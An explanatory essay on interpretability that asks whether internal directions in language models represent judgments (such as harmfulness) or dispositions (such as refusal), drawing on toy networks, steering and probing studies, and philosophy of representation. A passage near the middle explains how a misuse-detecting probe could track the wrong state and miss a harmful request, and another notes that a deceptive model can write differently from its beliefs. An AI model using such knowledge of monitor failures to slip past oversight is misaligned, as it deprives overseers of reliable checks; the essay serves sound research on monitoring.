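# Telling belief-like representations apart from action-like ones in neural networks

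## Directions inside a network and the two things they can mean

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this research on language models concerns *directions*, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that vary with some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers can find such a pattern, strengthen it while the network runs, and watch the output change, but interpreting the change is harder. If strengthening a pattern makes a model refuse a harmless request, the pattern may carry a judgment that the request is harmful, or it may carry only a disposition to refuse. A state is *belief-like* if its function is to match how things are, in which case it can be mistaken, and *action-like* if its function is to bring about an output.

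### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model works on text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, the word "Colosseum" takes four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of *layers*, each of which revises it. The list at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. A ten-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 320 activations, each of which may contain several thousand numbers.

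A layer can use activations at earlier token positions but not later ones, so the last token of a request is the first place where an activation can reflect the whole request. Researchers very often measure activations there. To produce any response, including a refusal, the model converts its activation after the final layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

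*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that activations hold much information about what a model is computing, but are lists of numbers that are hard for people to interpret. Directions are one way to interpret them.

### Finding a direction

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Most methods assume that a model represents a concept along a direction, and that points further along it represent more of the concept. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*, and it is disputed. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) lists circles and curved surfaces among the alternatives. The methods here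 are useful as long as the representations are approximately linear.

The simplest recipe is the *difference of means*. Collect activations from texts that have the property and from texts that lack it, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average activation with the property and $\mu_0$ the average without. It can take very little data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied models that call software tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests per tool, and the difference between two such averages gave them a direction from one tool to the other. The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets, wanted or not. For that reason Wehner and colleagues recommend pairs of texts that match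 in all but the property of interest.

The other common method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score $w \cdot h$. Training adjusts the weights until high scores go with one label and low scores with the other. The weights form a vector $w$, which can also serve as a direction.

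The two recipes generally give different vectors. Suppose two numbers in the activation each rise by 1 on average when the property is present, but also fluctuate independently for unrelated reasons, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 4. The difference of means is (1, 1). The best linear probe for normally distributed data divides each entry of that difference by the corresponding variance to give the noisier number less weight, which yields (1, ¼). If the numbers are correlated, the probe is $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class.

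Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions, from the variance-corrected direction to the plain difference of means. They tested how well each one detected truthfulness or sentiment and how well it changed the model's behaviour. To keep the comparison fair, they pushed along each direction only until the model's predictions on unrelated text changed by a fixed amount. In all three models, the direction that changed behaviour best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the concept best. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So a direction that works well as a probe may not work well for changing behaviour, even before we consider what kind of state it represents.

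### Steering, removal and patching

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen 3.5-2B, that wrote almost no Chinese in the test until the experimenters added an English-to-Chinese direction. When they added it in layers 17 to 23, the model wrote large amounts of Chinese and stayed fairly stable. In the tool-calling experiments, steering toward a chosen tool switched the generated call to that tool in 56–78% of tool pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs out of 210, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its length.

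*Removal* takes away whatever part of an activation lies along a direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Removing a direction from an activation means subtracting the activation's component along that direction. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (1, 1), the dot product is 7 and the direction's squared length is 2, so the component is 7/2 times (1, 1), or (3.5, 3.5). Subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which has no component along (1, 1). If a behaviour disappears after the removal, the network was relying on something along that direction.

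*Patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the model now produces "Paris", replacing that activation was enough, in this setting, to change the answer. The experimenter normally repeats this across layers and positions to find which activations have this effect.

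The more common way to disable part of a network, setting its activations to zero, is cruder. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the same landmark to explain why. An activation in the Colosseum run may record that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing the activation destroys all three pieces of information, whereas patching lets the experimenter choose which to vary. Activations from an Italian version of the prompt change the language and keep the landmark, while activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark and keep the language. Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish two uses of patching. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is *sufficient* for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests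 whether it is *necessary*.

### A network with two units

All of these methods show that some internal state affects the output, but not what that state is for. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about steering, but in *From Weights to Activations* they warn that a change in behaviour does not show that anyone has captured the reasoning behind it. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difficulty exactly.

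Suppose the network has two internal numbers, called *units*. Unit *j* holds the judgment of whether a request is harmful, with 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one. Unit *d* holds the disposition to refuse. The network computes *j* first and then sets *d* = 2*j*. It refuses if *d* is above 1. When asked whether the request is harmful, it answers "harmful" if *j* is above 0.5 and "harmless" otherwise.

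Because *d* comes after *j*, an edit to *j* carries through to *d*, while an edit to *d* leaves *j* alone.

| Request and edit | *j* | *d* | Refuses? | Answer about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no edit | 0 | 0 | no | "harmless" |
| Harmful, no edit | 1 | 2 | yes | "harmful" |
| Harmless, add 1 to *j* | 1 | 2 | yes | "harmful" |
| Harmless, add 2 to *d* | 0 | 2 | yes | "harmless" |
| Harmful, set *j* to 0 | 0 | 0 | no | "harmless" |
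| Harmful, set *d* to 0 | 1 | 0 | no | "harmful" |

A researcher who records only whether the network refuses cannot distinguish a change in its judgment from a change in its action. Adding 1 to *j* makes the network misjudge a harmless request as harmful and refuse it. Adding 2 to *d* also makes it refuse the request, even though it still judges the request to be harmless.

Varying the strength of the push does not distinguish *j* from *d*. In ordinary use, *j* moves by 1 between harmless and harmful requests, and *d* moves by 2. If either unit is pushed by a fraction *s* of its usual movement, the network starts refusing at the same point, just past *s* = 0.5. Removal does not distinguish them either, because the last two rows both end in compliance. Patching also gives the same result for both units. Copying either one from the harmful run into the harmless run produces a refusal, and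 copying either one the other way prevents a refusal, so by this measure both units are sufficient and necessary for refusal.

The answer about harm separates them only because the network's design makes that answer depend on *j*. In a real model, nobody knows beforehand which numbers correspond to *j*, or whether the model's answer to a question about harm depends on them. The word "harmful" is also an output, and an internal state might make that word more likely without representing a judgment about harm.

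A probe might seem to offer a way out, since it reads the inside of the network and ignores behaviour. Fit one to ordinary requests, with weights *a* and *b* on the two units. Its score is

$$a\,j + b\,d = a\,j + 2b\,j = (a + 2b)\,j$$

Because *d* equals 2*j* in every example, only the sum *a* + 2*b* affects the score. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the judgment, one with weights (0, 0.5) only the disposition to refuse, and one with weights (0.5, 0.25) a mixture. All three score 0 on every harmless request and 1 on every harmful one, so more such examples would not tell them apart. Their scores differ only when *d* no longer equals 2*j*. After the edit that adds 2 to *d* on a harmless request, they are 0, 1 and 0.5.

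The difference of means does no better, because over the pair (*j*, *d*) it is (1, 2), which includes both units. If the researcher adds that whole pattern after the network has computed *d*, the network refuses a harmless request and also labels it harmful. The refusal comes entirely from the 2 added to *d*, although the researcher might naturally call the whole pattern a harmfulness direction.

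Real models have the same ambiguity. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in chat models, and adding either one can make a model refuse. In the tool-calling study, Wu and colleagues could predict which tool a request needed by finding the tool whose average activation was closest to the request's activation. This might work because the model was preparing the call, or because the activation reflected what the request was about. A separate text-encoding model that received only the request predicted the right tool about as well, so the second explanation remains possible.

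The researchers then looked for cases where the two explanations predict different results. Shuffling the list of available tools leaves the request unchanged but sometimes changes which tool the model calls. If the activation reflected only the request, the prediction read from it should match the model's call under the current order no more often than its call under the other order. At the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, the prediction matched the current call 172 times and the other call 75 times, which is good evidence that the activation reflected the upcoming call. In Qwen 3 4B, it matched each call 76 times. In Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the current call 92 times and the other call 80 times, which fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Steering had switched the call for more than half the tool pairs in each of the three models, so successful steering did not reliably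 indicate what the reading reflected.

The label matters in practice because people already act on such readings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses probes to watch for misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. Anthropic's interpretability team wants more monitoring of this kind because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). If a monitor tracks *d* but its operators believe it tracks *j*, it will miss a harmful request that the model is about to fulfil. An engineer who suppresses *j* to reduce needless refusals will also damage the model's ability to recognise harm.

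## Representations that describe and representations that direct

In the two-unit network, the design determines which unit holds the judgment. To identify a judgment in a trained model, a researcher needs a criterion based only on what a state does and how it came to do it. Philosophers of mind have worked on such criteria for decades, mostly for animals, and much of that work also applies to networks.

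### Direction of fit

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. Suppose the list includes butter and the bag contains none. If it is a shopping list, the bag is wrong and the shopper should go back for butter, but if it is an inventory, the list is wrong and someone should cross butter out. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. The world should come to match a directive representation, while a descriptive representation should match the world.

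That "should" needs an explanation, since no one inside a brain or a network decides how to use the list. Millikan explains it through function. For her, the function of a type of thing is, roughly, whatever things of that type have done that explains why they kept being reproduced. They need not do it often. Most eyeblink reflexes keep nothing out of the eye, but protecting the eye is still the reflex's function.

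A representation is directive, on her account, if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. Desires are directive even if most of them are never fulfilled. A representation is descriptive if what it represents must be the case for the mechanisms that use it to succeed in their normal way. Someone who believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet might use the belief to keep dry or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, and neither use can succeed in the normal way unless the umbrella is there.

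Some simple signals both describe and direct. When a hen finds food, she makes a call whose function is to bring her chicks to her, so the call is directive. It only feeds them if there is food where she stands, so it is also descriptive. The honeybee's dance likewise represents where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. Millikan named these *pushmi-pullyu* representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books, and a plainer name is *two-way*. The descriptive and directive contents can differ, as in the hen's call ("food here" and "come here"), or be the same. Millikan thinks they are probably the same in human intentions, because one representation of what a person is going to do both guides the action and lets the person plan around it.

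She also argues that two-way representations are more primitive than the pure kinds. Pure descriptions and pure goals are useless until they are combined with each other, which requires inference, and the chick needs no inference. If training resembles evolution in this respect, the simplest result of training a model to refuse harmful requests would be a single state that increases with the harmfulness of the request and triggers refusal. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that every network contains a separate *j* and *d*.

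### Shea's definitions

In the middle layers of a network, descriptive states can't be distinguished from directive ones by defining the first as states that inputs cause and the second as states that cause outputs. Nearly every activation there, including *j* and *d*, depends on the input and affects the output.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, looks instead at how a state helps the system succeed, and gives the definitions in three steps. The first step defines a *task function* as an output that the system produces robustly, across varied conditions, and that has the right kind of history. That history may be natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape are both part of the chain of events, but only getting the grape directly reinforces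 the behaviour.

The second step is to find internal states whose correlations explain how the system performs its task functions. A state usually correlates with many things, and Shea looks for the correlation that explains success directly, without relying on another. For example, a state in a monkey's brain may correlate with both activity in its visual cortex and the colour of an object. If the colour determines whether the monkey gets a reward, the correlation with colour explains the reward directly, while the correlation with visual cortex explains it only through the relation between visual cortex and colour.

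The third step asks how the condition enters the explanation. For an internal state *R* and a condition *C*:

- *R* has the directive content "produce *C*" if *R*'s producing *C* is part of the direct explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
- *R* has the descriptive content "*C* obtains" if *C*'s obtaining when *R* occurs is part of that explanation, by a route that does not go through *R*'s producing *C*.

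As a rule of thumb, a descriptive state is useful because *C* already holds, or is likely to hold by the time the system acts, whereas a directive state would be pointless if *C* already held. The last clause of the second definition is necessary because every successful directive makes its own condition more likely. A state that directs an animal to get sugar tends to occur before the animal gets sugar, so without the clause it would automatically count as a prediction that sugar is coming.

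To illustrate the definitions, suppose we extend the two-unit network to handle two tasks. In a chat it helps or refuses, and in a sorting task it labels requests "harmful" or "harmless" for an archive. A third unit, *c*, is 1 in a chat and 0 in the sorting task, and now *d* = 2*jc*.

| Request | Job | *j* | *c* | *d* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | chat | 1 | 1 | 2 | refusal |
| Harmful | sorting | 1 | 0 | 0 | "harmful" |
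| Harmless | chat | 0 | 1 | 0 | help |
| Harmless | sorting | 0 | 0 | 0 | "harmless" |

In all four cases, unit *j* is high exactly when the request is harmful, but it matches refusal in only three. Unit *d* matches refusal in all four cases and harm in only three. Unit *j* is correctly labeled descriptive because it matches the harm already in the request, and unit *d* is correctly labeled directive because it contributes by producing refusals.

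Without the sorting job, *c* would always be 1, and both units would correlate perfectly with harm and with refusal. Shea counts as two-way the output states of a categorisation model, which correlate tightly with both an object's category and the box in which the system places it. By the same reasoning, *d* in the original network would probably be two-way, even though its designer meant it as a bare disposition. How a state is classified can therefore depend on how varied the network's tasks are.

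### Choosing by colour or by motion

Mante and colleagues (2013) studied a real brain with a similar layout, in an experiment that Shea analyses in detail. Macaque monkeys watched a screen of moving red and green dots. On each trial, one colour was more common and the dots drifted overall to the left or right. A yellow square or a blue cross at the bottom of the screen showed whether colour or motion mattered on that trial. The monkey answered by moving its eyes to one of two circles, one red and one green, on opposite sides of the screen. The correct circle was the one in the more common colour on colour trials, and the one on the side the dots were drifting toward on motion trials.

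Suppose most of the dots are red and drift left, while the red circle is on the right. Given the same dots, the monkey should look right in the colour task and left in the motion task.

Recordings and modelling indicated that a network in the prefrontal cortex gathers evidence about both colour and motion, regardless of which is relevant. Its activity varies along one dimension with colour and along another with motion. The cue determines which dimension drives the choice. The other dimension still carries information about its feature but has little or no effect on eye movements.

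The task function here is getting juice, the reward for a correct answer. A state that occurs with red dots helps the monkey get juice because the dots are mostly red when the state occurs. The state does not make them red, so it is descriptive, and the motion state is descriptive for the same reason. The state set by the cue is also descriptive because it represents which feature will earn the reward. The choice state is directive because it helps the monkey get juice by moving its eyes.

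Shea does not count the choice state as descriptive, although it correlates with a compound condition about the dots, along the lines of "mostly red or mostly moving left". Other states correlate more tightly with colour, motion and task, and once the explanation includes them, the compound condition adds nothing. He therefore finds separate descriptive and directive states here, and none that do both.

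What the colour state represents is still somewhat vague. It might represent that most of the dots are red, or that the moving surface in the middle of the screen is mostly red, and both explain the juice reward equally well. Shea thinks a theory should leave this open. Language models will often have the same vagueness. A state could be clearly descriptive even if nothing settles whether it represents "this request is harmful" or "people would object to this request".

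In this example, steering the colour state should barely move the eyes during the motion task, whereas steering the choice state should move them in both tasks. An experimenter who used only the colour task would find that steering either state moves the eyes.

### When a command also describes

A directive state can later acquire a descriptive function. Shea's example is the motor command to hold the right arm out horizontally. The command is directive because it causes the arm to rise. A raised arm upsets the body's balance, and muscles in the legs and pelvis tighten to compensate before sensory feedback could show that the arm has moved. This adjustment relies on the command as a reliable sign of where the arm is about to be. If the arm stayed down, the adjustment would waste effort and push the body off balance the other way.

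The command has both descriptive and directive content, although the definition of descriptive content seems to exclude it because it causes the arm to rise. The balancing muscles would work just as well if they responded to a state that detected some other sign that the arm was going up. The explanation of their success therefore does not depend on the command causing the movement.

Small differences in wiring change this conclusion. If the brain first turns a copy of the command into a separate estimate of where the arm will be, the estimate is descriptive and the command remains purely directive. Other cases are hard to classify even when the wiring is known. In the worm *C. elegans*, the signal that drives forward movement also cancels a reflex that would interfere. Shea mentions two readings of this signal. It may describe the movement to the part of the nervous system that controls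 the reflex, or it may just be a second instruction, to suppress the reflex.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose later layers use a refusal state as a sign that a refusal is coming, and keep the rest of the reply short. The state would then describe the model's own next output, but it would still not be a judgment that the request is harmful.

### Triggers

Many simple components help a system succeed by producing an effect. A spinal motoneuron, for example, makes a muscle contract, which helps explain how the animal moves. It is less clear that the neuron's firing represents the command "contract". Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that it does not, because the neuron can cause contraction in only one way and an ordinary causal description already explains what happens. Similarly, the heart can distribute oxygen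 only by pumping blood. Ward calls such states *triggers*.

On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours. A state in the premotor cortex can produce grasping with different fingers, from different starting positions and around different objects. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the grocery store, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying that the system represents an outcome helps in such cases because it explains why the result stays the same while the movements vary. The bee's dance also meets this condition, since bees must fly differently in different winds to reach the nectar.

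Ward makes two refinements. First, the alternatives need only be possible, so a premotor state that has always produced the same grip still qualifies if it would produce another grip after the loss of a finger. Second, the state's contribution must be specific, so that fine changes in the state make fine changes in the outcome. Throwing a ball requires balance, but the parts of the cerebellum that keep a person upright do not represent "throw the ball", because their contribution to the throw is not specific in this way.

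Suppose two directions in a language model each make replies to harmless requests begin with "Sorry". One is a trigger, which only raises the probability of that word. The other is directive and produces refusal. An experimenter can tell them apart by blocking the word, but not by counting the replies that begin with it. When the word is blocked, the model steered along the trigger direction picks the next most likely word and may go on to help. Steered along the refusal direction, it declines in some other way, perhaps with "I can't do that", or in French if the user writes in French.

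The specificity requirement matters here too, because a large enough push along almost any direction will make a model produce gibberish. Gibberish can take many forms and doesn't help the user, but a direction that produces it does not represent "refuse".

The weak point of this criterion is how to count behaviours. A motoneuron releases its transmitter at many junctions with the muscle, and a heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If each of these is a different behaviour, neurons and hearts represent after all. Ward suggests two replies and admits that both have problems. Researchers could let the purpose of their explanation decide, but then whether a state is a representation would depend on that purpose. Or they could count two behaviours as different only when the system that uses the state treats them differently, but this may be circular. The problem is worse for language models,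 because even "I can't" and "I cannot" are different outputs. Researchers can avoid most of the dispute by testing large differences, such as replying in another language or filling in a form instead of writing a sentence.

Shea would probably resist the whole requirement. He objects to a similar proposal by Carolyn Price because it leaves motor programs out of the explanation of behaviour. Ward accepts that scientists would have to withdraw many of their claims about what motor states represent. Shea and Ward disagree about which action-like states count as representations, but none of these states is a belief on either view. The disagreement still matters in practice to someone who steers a model, because a trigger affects only its one behaviour, while a directive state can affect outputs that nobody tested.

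### Does everything do both?

Calling a representation "two-way" is informative only if some representations are not. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that on Millikan's theory, all of them are. In that theory, one mechanism produces a representation and another uses it. The user is supposed to bring about certain effects, and it can succeed only when some condition holds. That condition is the representation's descriptive content. But the representation helps the user by leading it to those effects, and Millikan says that a state with the function of leading its user to an effect represents that effect as something to be done. So every representation necessarily has both descriptive and directive content.

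A defender of Millikan might say that only states tightly linked to one particular response have directive content. Artiga replies with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. If some beavers hid at the sound, some fled, some guarded the burrow and some stopped to reflect, the splash would still mean danger, because all these reactions had been useful only when danger was near. But this explanation requires specifying a definite set of reactions, and the splash then has the function of producing some member of that set. The splash therefore still has directive content, though it is the vaguer "hide or flee or guard or reflect".

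Shea replies that such a long disjunction explains almost nothing. It does not explain why a beaver reliably does any one of these things or why the habit lasted, and no plausible account of the processing includes a step that represents the disjunction. His definition of directive content requires that producing *C* explain the system's success, so the disjunction does not qualify. He thinks Millikan could give a similar answer. The reply seems right for networks too. A harm state may lead to a refusal in a chat and a label in an archive, but it is not an instruction just because it always leads to some output.

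Another reply is that Artiga has found a conflict, but Millikan's theory is at fault. Two-way states help explain how simple organisms fit their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, whatever theory of content turns out to be correct. If Millikan's theory does not allow for purely descriptive or purely directive states as well, it needs to be revised.

However, this defence narrows the category of two-way representations. It suits bacteria and barnacles better than human thought, where inference is available. It also relies on a strict reading of Millikan's remark that a two-way representation is more than a description joined to a directive. On that reading, a state is a compound if the system can extract the description and reason with it separately. Shea's motor command looks doubtful by that standard, since the balancing muscles use only its descriptive side. For work on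 networks, the looser sense, in which one state both describes and directs, is more practical because a researcher can seldom tell in advance which parts of a state's content the later layers can use separately.

### What counts as success for a trained network

All of these definitions depend on what the system is supposed to achieve. On Shea's account, a language model could have task functions even though it has no offspring and does not need to eat, because the histories Shea lists include learning from feedback. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) works out what this implies for the usual stages of training.

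In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model according to how far its prediction was from the actual next token. This stabilises a disposition to continue text in likely ways. If the most likely continuation is false, nothing in the process corrects it. Developers then fine-tune many models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. When reviewers mark an answer down because it is false, its falsehood helps cause the model's later behaviour. Williams concludes that fine-tuned models can have tasks that involve giving true and appropriate answers, whereas the task of a model with only pre-training is to predict text.

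The difference affects what counts as an error. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" when asked for the capital would still correctly predict what most people write, but its answer would be wrong.

A model with only pre-training may still represent more than text. Williams points out that such a model might use facts to predict words. For example, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then change them. An experimenter could test this by adjusting the model's internal arrangement of countries and capitals, once to fit the facts more closely and once to fit the statistics of text, in which "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Whichever adjustment improves the model's performance at its task more indicates what the arrangement is for.

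So "task function" is meaningful for a trained network, and researchers with access to the training process can know its history far better than they know any animal's. But that history may still not settle what they want to know. Reviewers reward what looks true and harmless to them, and the second network only approximates the reviewers. A state that tracks what reviewers dislike might explain the rewards as well as one that tracks harm, or better. Shea's provision for design helps a little. If a company builds a model to decline harmful requests, and the model does so robustly, then declining them is one of its functions. This establishes a function of the whole model, but not what each state inside it contributes.

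### Four verdicts on a direction

Together, these accounts allow four verdicts on a direction that makes a model refuse.

| Verdict | What the state is for | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | matching a condition | "this request is harmful" | the request is harmless |
| Directive | an outcome, through whatever behaviour it takes | "decline", in any wording | the model helps anyway |
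| Trigger | one fixed behaviour | a higher probability of "Sorry" | the word does not appear |
| Two-way | both matching a condition and producing a response | "harmful, so decline" | in either of the first two ways |

Only a state judged descriptive or two-way can be mistaken about the world. Neither verdict is enough to make the state a belief in the full sense, for which Herrmann and Levinstein set further criteria. A verdict also applies to a state only in a particular role. Shea suggests that a place cell in a rat's brain, which is active when the rat is at a certain spot, may describe the rat's location at one moment and serve as a target for its next move at another. A direction in a language model could similarly change roles from one prompt to the next.

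A single vector can also combine two states, as the difference of means did in the original network. An experimenter can edit the two parts of such a vector separately, whereas a genuine two-way state would have no separate parts to edit. The vector is easy to mistake for a two-way state because it rises with harm and produces refusals.

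## What a state must do to count as a belief

A state can be wrong about something without being a belief. A fuel gauge can give a wrong reading, for example, but hardly anyone would say that it believes the tank is full. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a state inside a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and it is more belief-like the better it meets all four together. No single criterion is sufficient, because states that are not beliefs can also meet it.

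### Accuracy

*Accuracy* requires that readings of the state be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. There is little point in attributing beliefs to a model if true beliefs don't help explain why it performs well. The restriction to easy questions follows how people interpret a stranger's language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about harder ones, such as monetary policy.

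However, researchers can only score readings against settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's examples "accepted by the scientific community" and "true and easily verifiable online". A state that tracked either property would score as well as a belief on a list of capital cities. It would differ from a belief mainly on obscure or disputed questions. Those are the questions on which researchers most want to know what the model believes, but they can't grade the answers.

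A probe can score well on plain statements by tracking something that merely coincides with truth, and negated statements can reveal this. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed to read truth from activations. At the last layer of LLaMA 30B, a probe trained on other subjects classified 83% of plain scientific statements correctly. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the plain scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised this only to 53%. A state that tracked whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would produce roughly this pattern. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme reversal in early layers, where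 probes for plain statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements, so the result also depends on the layer tested.

### Coherence

*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. If the model strongly believes a statement, it should disbelieve the negation, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The readings should also extend to combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

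Some checks can't distinguish a state that scores statements by their truth from one that scores them by their falsity. Suppose a state gives false statements 1 and true statements 0. Its scores for a statement and its negation still add up to 1. Checking conjunctions reveals the reversal: if A is true and B is false, the state scores A at 0 and "A and B" at 1, although a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

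Any complete and consistent story passes even a full set of coherence checks. For example, the statements that hold in a history where Napoleon won at Waterloo obey every law of logic, and a model writing a novel set in that history may well track them. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence is not enough for belief because too many other structures satisfy it, including truth in some other possible world.

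### Uniformity

*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the state work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The state would fail if true statements about cities lay at one end of a direction and true statements about plants lay at the other. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth piecemeal, but then nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject. Because the requirement serves the researcher, meeting it is only weak evidence of what the state does in the model. For example, a state that records whether a text is in English can also be read the same way for every subject.

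*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a less trivial example in Llama-3.3-70B. One probe, trained on many kinds of statement together, separated true from false in definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and also worked on several tests of lying. Steering along a general direction like this one slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along subject-specific directions strengthened it. The general direction does very well on accuracy and uniformity but may play no part in producing true answers.

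### Use, and used for what

The remaining criterion, *use*, bears most on telling judgments from dispositions. The model must tend to use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with two imagined edits. In the first, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. In the second, a shopper who wants to save money can buy a record player for $50 at one store or $75 at another. After a similar edit to "75 is bigger than 50", the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

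It is easier to test whether a model uses a representation of grammar than whether it uses a belief. If an experimenter changes the internal number of "People" from plural to singular, the model should favour "is" over "are". A belief has no such fixed effect on output, because an honest model and a deceptive one can write different things from the same belief. Both do better when their beliefs are true, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether performance gets worse as the belief becomes false. They concede that nobody has comprehensive tests, because nobody understands a model's overall algorithm.

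But damaging an action-like state makes performance worse too. In the two-unit network, setting *d* to 0 makes the network fulfil harmful requests. Emotions raise a similar problem. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to emotion representations in language models and finds the strongest evidence for use, because altering those representations systematically changes behaviour. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, which are not true or false. So if "use" only means that editing the state changes behaviour, emotions and dispositions to refuse meet the criterion as well as beliefs.

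In the record-player example, the model's new answer is wrong, but it would be right if 75 were smaller than 50. This suggests a better, stricter test. Many different tasks use a belief, each in its own way, so an edit to the belief should change each task's output to what would be appropriate if the edited belief were true. The table compares such an edit with one that only makes the model more likely to answer "the second".

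| Task | No edit | Model judges 75 to be less than 50 | Model inclined to say "the second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheaper player (first $50, second $75) | the first | the second | the second |
| Sell to the higher bidder (first $50, second $75) | the second | the first | the second |
| Name the larger number, 50 or 75 | 75 | 50 | 75 |

An experimenter who tested only the buying task would see no difference between the two edits.

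A directive state can also affect many behaviours, so variety of behaviour is not enough to make a state count as a belief. A goal of saving money affects shopping, travel and heating in different ways, but strengthening it always pushes towards spending less. The effect of the edited judgment about 75 and 50 depends on the model's goal. A model trying to save money overpays, and a model trying to spend as much as possible underspends. Likewise, a judgment that a message is harmful should lead a model to refuse in a chat, but to hand the message over when an investigator asks for the most dangerous messages in an archive. A stronger disposition to refuse would make the model withhold the message from the investigator.

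A state that serves a single task, such as the one behind the hen's food call, can describe the world perfectly well, so the proposal may seem too strict about such states. But because the criteria come in degrees, it seems acceptable to call them descriptive but not very belief-like. Counting tasks also requires care, because a state that only triggers the word "harmful" would affect a classification, a safety rating and a summary if all three contained that word. A lack of effect in one task is only weak evidence that a state is not a belief, since a model may hold a belief that it does not act on in that task.

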